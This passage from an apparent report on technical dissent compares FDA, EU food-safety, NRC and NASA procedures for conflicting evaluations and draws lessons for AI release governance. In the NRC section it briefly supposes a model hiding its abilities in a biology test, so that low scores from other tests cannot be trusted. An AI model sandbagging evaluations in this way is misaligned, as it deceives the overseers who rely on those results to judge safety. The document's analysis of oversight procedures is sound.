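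Even a clear failure would not prove that Woodcock or Marks decided badly. Woodcock told the advisers that accelerated approval means that "sometimes we will collectively get it wrong". It is fairer to judge the policy by how often later trials confirm the benefit, and how quickly the FDA acts when they do not. Unger predicted that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market whether or not anyone verified its benefit. He wrote in 2016 that the FDA had never succeeded in withdrawing a drug on the grounds that a confirmatory study had failed to verify its benefit.

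The agency has since become better at this. In 2022 Congress strengthened the agency's powers over late and failed confirmatory trials, and the next year the agency withdrew its approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Still, patients' years-long wait for eteplirsen's results is a stronger criticism of the drug's approval than the uncertainty in 2016, because Woodcock justified accepting that uncertainty partly by pointing to the studies that would reduce it.

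### The European rule on diverging opinions

European food law has a rule for disagreements between agencies, whereas the FDA's staff procedures cover disagreements inside one agency. Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002, the law that created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), requires EFSA to look out for conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of other bodies doing similar work. When EFSA finds a possible conflict, it must contact the other body, make sure they share all relevant information, and identify the points in dispute.

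If a substantial disagreement remains, and the other body is an EU agency, one of the European Commission's scientific committees or a national authority in the EU, both sides must work together and either resolve it or publish a joint document that explains the contested points and the uncertainties in the data.

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows where this duty ends. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

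IARC and EFSA both assessed glyphosate's hazard, meaning whether it can cause cancer at all, and reached conflicting conclusions. A common explanation is that regulators instead assess risk, meaning how likely a substance is to cause cancer at the doses people encounter. That doesn't account for EFSA's conclusion, but it does explain why a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency could conclude in 2016 that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer, since a substance can be hazardous at high doses and pose little risk at low ones.

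EFSA and IARC used partly different evidence. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself and relied heavily on unpublished studies from manufacturers. IARC used publicly available evidence and also considered commercial weedkillers, which contain glyphosate and other chemicals. The two agencies also interpreted some of the same mouse studies differently. IARC gave weight to signs that tumors became more common as the dose rose. EFSA discounted those signs, partly because the tumors appeared at very high doses and direct comparisons with untreated mice were not statistically significant.

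Article 30 required EFSA to contact IARC but did not require a joint document, because IARC is neither an EU nor a national body. EFSA explained the differences in its own publications. Dozens of scientists publicly disputed its reasoning, and the argument continued for years. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and renewed it again in 2023 for ten years.

The full rule applied in 2023 to bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. EFSA cut the daily intake it considered safe by a factor of 20,000, mainly because exposed mice had more of a certain type of immune cell. The European Medicines Agency objected that nobody had shown that this change leads to disease, which resembles Unger's objection to the dystrophin results. Germany's risk assessment institute also disagreed and proposed a limit 1,000 times as high as EFSA's. EFSA published a joint document with each body explaining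 where they differed. These documents showed the European Commission which steps in the reasoning were in dispute, though they did not end the disagreement. The Commission banned the chemical from most food packaging in December 2024.

### What carries over to AI companies

The biggest difference between the FDA and an AI company is that the FDA's decision-maker does not sell the product. An AI company's chief executive can gain a great deal from a release, whereas Woodcock earned nothing from eteplirsen. An AI company also designs many of the tests it uses to judge its own model, instead of reviewing trials run by others as the FDA does. A procedure that barely protects dissent at the FDA would probably protect it less at an AI company.

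Regulators with no financial interest can still face pressure. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval of eteplirsen, and one member of the review team described the meetings with patient groups as intense and intimidating. Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", since it might otherwise lack the money to continue its research. A government regulator for AI could face similar pressure from users, politicians and companies that say a delay would ruin them.

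An AI company could easily copy several parts of the FDA's system. It could require each evaluation team to submit its conclusions in writing before any executive states a preference. The eteplirsen reviewers stopped arguing once they knew what Woodcock wanted, which this rule would have made less likely. The company could also keep objections in a file that nobody may alter and require the decision-maker to answer them. Anthropic already sends written criticism of its Risk Reports to the people who decide, but does not require them to reply.

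A panel with one member nominated by the dissenter would also be useful. If the objection is to the chief executive's decision, the panel should report to the board, or it will have the same weakness as the panel that Unger skipped. Fifty business days is too long for most AI releases, but a panel that examined one disputed claim might finish in a week.

Releases based on uncertain evidence could carry conditions like those of accelerated approval, but with stricter enforcement. A company that relied on a reassuring quiz over an alarming laboratory trial could commit to reporting results from a new trial by a fixed date, with automatic restrictions on the model if they were late. This would work for a model the company runs on its own servers, but not for one whose weights it had published.

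Article 30 suits disputes between a company and an outside evaluator, though it would not help a team that had lost an argument inside a company. For example, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute published tests that ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. Under a similar rule, they would have had to share their methods and either explain the difference or publish a joint account of what they could not explain. They could then have run each other's tests to see whether the choice of targets, the wording of the instructions or something else had reversed the ranking.

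## How nuclear regulators and space agencies handle technical dissent

The FDA's formal appeals mostly begin once a manager has made a decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets employees object both before and after. NASA pays some of its engineers from outside a project's budget and requires their agreement before the project accepts a safety risk. (David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, had nuclear plants in mind when he called for more careful planning.)

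### Non-concurrence

Several people review an NRC document, such as an inspection report, before a manager signs it. They normally "concur", meaning they accept the parts they are responsible for. Under rules from the NRC (2020), anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can refuse and file a non-concurrence.

1. The employee first discusses the problem with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee fills in a form with the reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative.
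2. The supervisor reads the form and adds comments if the employee has asked for a written answer.
3. A coordinator summarizes the issues, and the employee can correct the summary. The coordinator then writes an evaluation. If the agency changes nothing, the coordinator has to record why.
4. The form goes to everyone reviewing the draft. People who had already agreed to it can withdraw their agreement.
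5. A senior manager, normally one level above the person signing the document, approves the answer. Except in rare cases, nobody can issue the document before then.

The employee can still refuse to concur at the end, but the agency can issue the document anyway. The objection delays the document, and managers are not allowed to blame the employee for the delay. If the document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, the form recording the objection goes with it. In one paper about changes to plant inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners about a colleague's objection to a proposed screening rule.

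Sending the objection back to the other reviewers would be useful at an AI company. If a model had hidden its abilities in a biology test, the cybersecurity team would want to know before relying on the low scores from its own tests.

### Differing professional opinions

Once the NRC has taken a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. The written filing must describe the agency's position, the objection to it, and the possible consequences of keeping that position (NRC, 2023).

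A panel, usually of three people, then reviews the objection. One member comes from a list that the objector can supply. The chair normally works outside the office handling the objection, and as far as possible nobody on the panel helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees with the objector on a summary of the issues, investigates, and writes a report.

The report is not binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and explains it in a memo. Employees can then appeal within 15 business days, but contractors cannot. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, the NRC's top staff official, whose decision is final.

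The office head may therefore be judging an objection to their own office's work, as Janet Woodcock did with eteplirsen. But the NRC's executive director can rule on the technical question, while the FDA's review board could only examine the process.

The 2023 rules aimed for a decision within 135 business days and an appeal decision within another 77, or about ten months altogether. That is too slow for some disputes. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62, and staff filed differing professional opinions. A review that took the full 135 business days would have ended after the extension expired.

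In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter targets for resolving staff dissent. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the agency now aims to resolve them in 11 to 15. For differing professional opinions, it aims for 11 to 21. Staff will work on a case full time instead of fitting it around their normal duties, and will first check whether the agency has already answered the same objection. Two trial cases, both non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 days.

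The NRC will also rank each objection by its importance to safety and spend more effort on the serious ones. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended matching the response to the stakes, and it is wasteful to spend months on a trivial complaint. But people often disagree about how important an objection is. A manager who thinks an objection is wrong will probably also think it is unimportant, so the ranking could settle the dispute before anyone has reviewed it. Two quick trials are too few to tell whether reviews will remain thorough.

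### How often staff object, and what they expect to happen

The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff use the two dissent procedures about ten times or fewer. That could mean informal discussion settles nearly everything, or that people are afraid to object. People interviewed for *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, widely agreed that the number of cases is a poor measure of success because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

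Surveys suggest fear is part of the explanation. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covers a survey of employees who had filed objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they had objected. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

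These are the objectors' own accounts, and some objectors may have had poor reviews for other reasons. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews. A later study by the agency's enforcement office, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may stop employees from raising concerns, but did not find conclusive evidence that reprisal was widespread.

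Most employees have never filed an objection, and their expectations matter too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. The Union is an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, and some of its figures need careful interpretation. Its *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* states that 100% of respondents in 2016 reported a negative consequence from filing one, but the NRC withheld the number of respondents to protect their anonymity, so the figure could represent only one or two people.

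### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon plant

Diablo Canyon is a nuclear plant on the California coast, owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In 2008 geologists discovered the Shoreline fault nearby. PG&E sent the NRC a new study of the local geology in 2011. Michael Peck, then the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, concluded from the study that three nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its design allowed.

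The dispute was mainly about which standard to use. Engineers measure shaking as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Shaking | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|
| Peck's standard, from the original design | 0.40 *g* |
| Los Osos fault, PG&E's estimate | 0.60 *g* |
| Shoreline fault, PG&E's estimate | 0.62 *g* |
| San Luis Bay fault, PG&E's estimate | 0.70 *g* |
| The NRC's standard, from the Hosgri evaluation | 0.75 *g* |

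The Hosgri evaluation dates from the 1970s, when the discovery of the large offshore Hosgri fault forced PG&E to reassess a plant it had largely built. Engineers checked the plant against stronger shaking, but with less conservative assumptions about how its structures and equipment would respond. A plant could therefore pass at 0.75 *g* under those assumptions and fail at 0.60 *g* under the original ones.

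NRC managers compared PG&E's estimates of the shaking from the three faults with the Hosgri figure, and all three estimates were below it. Peck used the same estimates but argued that the license required the original, stricter method for these faults, and all three estimates were above that method's limit. Measuring the faults again would probably not have helped, because the two sides needed a ruling on what the license required.

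In *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon* (2014), Peck writes that he began using both of the NRC's dissent procedures in 2012. He filed his differing professional opinion on July 19, 2013, arguing that Diablo Canyon needed a license amendment. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo’s Former Inspector Explains*, he noted no immediate or significant safety problem but warned that running a plant outside its design limits reduces its safety margins.

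PG&E had already applied for an amendment. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a group critical of the plant, told the Senate that the NRC had rejected the application for failing to meet the agency's requirements, then let the plant keep running.

The New Times reported that the review panel ruled against Peck. He appealed and lost again. The NRC published its answer on September 10, 2014, nearly 14 months after he filed his dissent. The Santa Barbara Independent quotes the agency's explanation that "there is more than one appropriate evaluation method".

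That only partly answers Peck. If two methods are acceptable and the plant passes only one, the agency should explain why it may rely on that one. Choosing a standard after seeing the results makes a pass less convincing. In the NRC's defense, the Hosgri evaluation was decades old, so nobody had devised it to help the plant pass.

The plant is still running, and in June 2025 the NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* rejected a petition to close it. This does not show who was right, since the earthquakes in question are rare. The panel, written answer and appeal in Peck's case gave the public a clear record of the disagreement, but none of them produced an answer he accepted.

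Objectors sometimes win, even when they argue that the agency has been too strict. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, NRC inspectors cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for five violations in 2017. An NRC employee objected that the citations were unjustified, and a panel agreed.

### Challenger

NASA designed its system for handling dissent after two accidents. Engineers had been worried before each one. On January 27, 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, forecasters expected freezing temperatures in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. They advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

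Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged Thiokol's advice not to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and approved the launch over their engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching the space shuttle Challenger was unsafe. Normally, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who made the final decision had not heard about the engineers' original advice against launching.

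The engineers had better evidence than they realized. They had seen O-ring damage after the coldest flight but also after one at 75°F, so temperature did not seem decisive. The commission looked at the flights without damage as well. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

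(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

Nobody presented this comparison that night. When objectors have to prove the danger, a hurried or incomplete analysis counts against them. If Thiokol's managers had been required to prove that a cold launch was safe, they could not have done so, because the shuttle had never flown in such cold.

### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted images of the wing in orbit, which the military could have provided. Shuttle managers did not pursue three separate requests for the images. The managers wanted to know whether the images were a mandatory requirement, but the engineers could not show that without using the images to find out how bad the damage was.

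Engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate how badly foam had damaged the heat-resistant tiles on the space shuttle Columbia. Crater predicted that the foam would have gone right through the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. They had little basis for doing so, since it had been calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had asked for images of the damage, wrote but never sent an email calling NASA's refusal to request them wrong and bordering on irresponsible.

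Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers had been in the unusual position of "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". It judged that NASA might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

The board also found that NASA's safety staff were largely silent during the mission and depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. It recommended an independent engineering authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

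### NASA's technical authorities

NASA adopted a modified version of that idea. A project manager is responsible for a mission's cost, schedule and success. Separate "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and crew health are responsible for technical standards and checking risks. They report through their own chains of command, and the project does not fund them.

A NASA project manager can accept a safety risk only if the relevant technical authorities agree. If the risk is to people's lives, those people or their representatives must also consent. The authorities are less independent of projects than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed, because many work at the same NASA centers as the projects they check, and the directors of those centers also want the projects to succeed.

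A NASA team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. After a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They present it to the next level of project management and of the technical authority at the same time. If the dispute remains unsettled, it can rise level by level to the NASA administrator. Presenting it to both chains at once makes it harder for a project manager to withhold an objection from superiors, as Marshall's managers did with Thiokol's advice. NASA also lets people raise concerns anonymously, as Harrison notes.

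### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first crewed flight, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Five of the capsule's 28 small maneuvering thrusters failed during the approach, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. Four of the five recovered in time for docking. NASA and Boeing then had to decide whether Starliner could safely bring the astronauts home.

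In July, engineers repeatedly fired a similar thruster at a test site in New Mexico to simulate the approach and the return. Heat made a small Teflon seal swell, which could restrict the flow of propellant. Later that month, they fired 27 of the capsule's thrusters in short bursts in orbit, and the results looked good.

Boeing saw the successful firings as evidence that the thrusters had recovered, and argued that Starliner had enough thrusters to return safely even if a few failed. NASA's engineers were more worried about the seals. They could not fully explain why the thrusters had recovered if the seals had changed shape, and the return would heat the thrusters far more than the short firings had, so they could not predict how likely several were to fail together.

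The firings in orbit tested the real capsule under easier conditions than the return, while the ground test imitated the return conditions on a different thruster. As with the virology quiz and the laboratory trial, neither result refuted the other. NASA decided that the remaining uncertainty was too great for a crew. Reuters reported that in the final vote in August, NASA's officials unanimously chose to bring the astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule, while Boeing voted for Starliner.

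Those who wanted to use the capsule had to show that it was safe, which reversed the burden of proof from Challenger. NASA also had a good alternative. The astronauts could wait safely on the station for SpaceX, though this would keep them in space for months longer.

Boeing's Starliner capsule landed safely without its crew in September 2024. A capsule too risky for a crew would probably still have landed safely, so the landing does not show that NASA was too cautious.

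NASA commissioned an investigation in February 2025 and published the results a year later (NASA, 2026). They were much less flattering than the vote. The agency classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. According to Smithsonian magazine, the investigators found "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" alongside hardware failures and gaps in testing. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that they blamed NASA's own leadership and culture.

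Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) reports that the investigators also found communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman acknowledged that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Boeing responded that it had made substantial technical progress and significant cultural changes since the flight, in a statement carried by SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

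NASA may have made a sensible decision about Starliner's return and still handled the disagreement badly. Its technical authorities also did not prevent the original problem. NASA approved the crewed flight even though some of the spacecraft's thrusters had failed on an uncrewed flight in 2022.

### Features that matter when evaluations conflict

| Feature | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Plant owners must show that they meet their license, but an employee challenging an NRC position must explain what is wrong with it | The project must show that a flight is safe enough |
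| Independent budget | None for objectors, though they can prepare their case in working hours | Technical authorities' funding comes from outside the project |
| Written answer | Required for a differing professional opinion, and on request for a non-concurrence | The decision on a formal dissent goes into the project's records |
| Right of appeal | One appeal, usually to the executive director | Level by level, up to the administrator |

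The burden of proof can decide a dispute by itself. In the earlier invented example, two conflicting tests left a 17% chance that a model was dangerous. The company will add safeguards if it has to show that the chance is below 5% before leaving them out, but not if the safety team has to show that the model is more likely dangerous than not. Anthropic put the burden on the case for safety when it released Claude Opus 4. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it effectively expected the uneasy testers to make the case against release.

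The Columbia accident suggests that an evaluation team should not have to prove a danger exists before running a small test for it. An AI company could give each team a fixed amount of computing power and staff time to investigate conflicting results without a product manager's permission. Larger tests would still need approval, because otherwise any team could delay a release indefinitely.

A separate budget would protect an AI company's evaluators less than it protects NASA's engineers. It could stop a product manager from cutting a team that found a problem, just as a bank's validators should not depend on the traders they check. But everyone at the company would still depend on the same business for their salary and shares, and the chief executive could still cut the budget.

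Written answers and appeals are easier to copy. The NRC's old timetable would have made an appeal impractical for most AI releases. If the new timetable works, a panel could review a disputed evaluation in two to four weeks.
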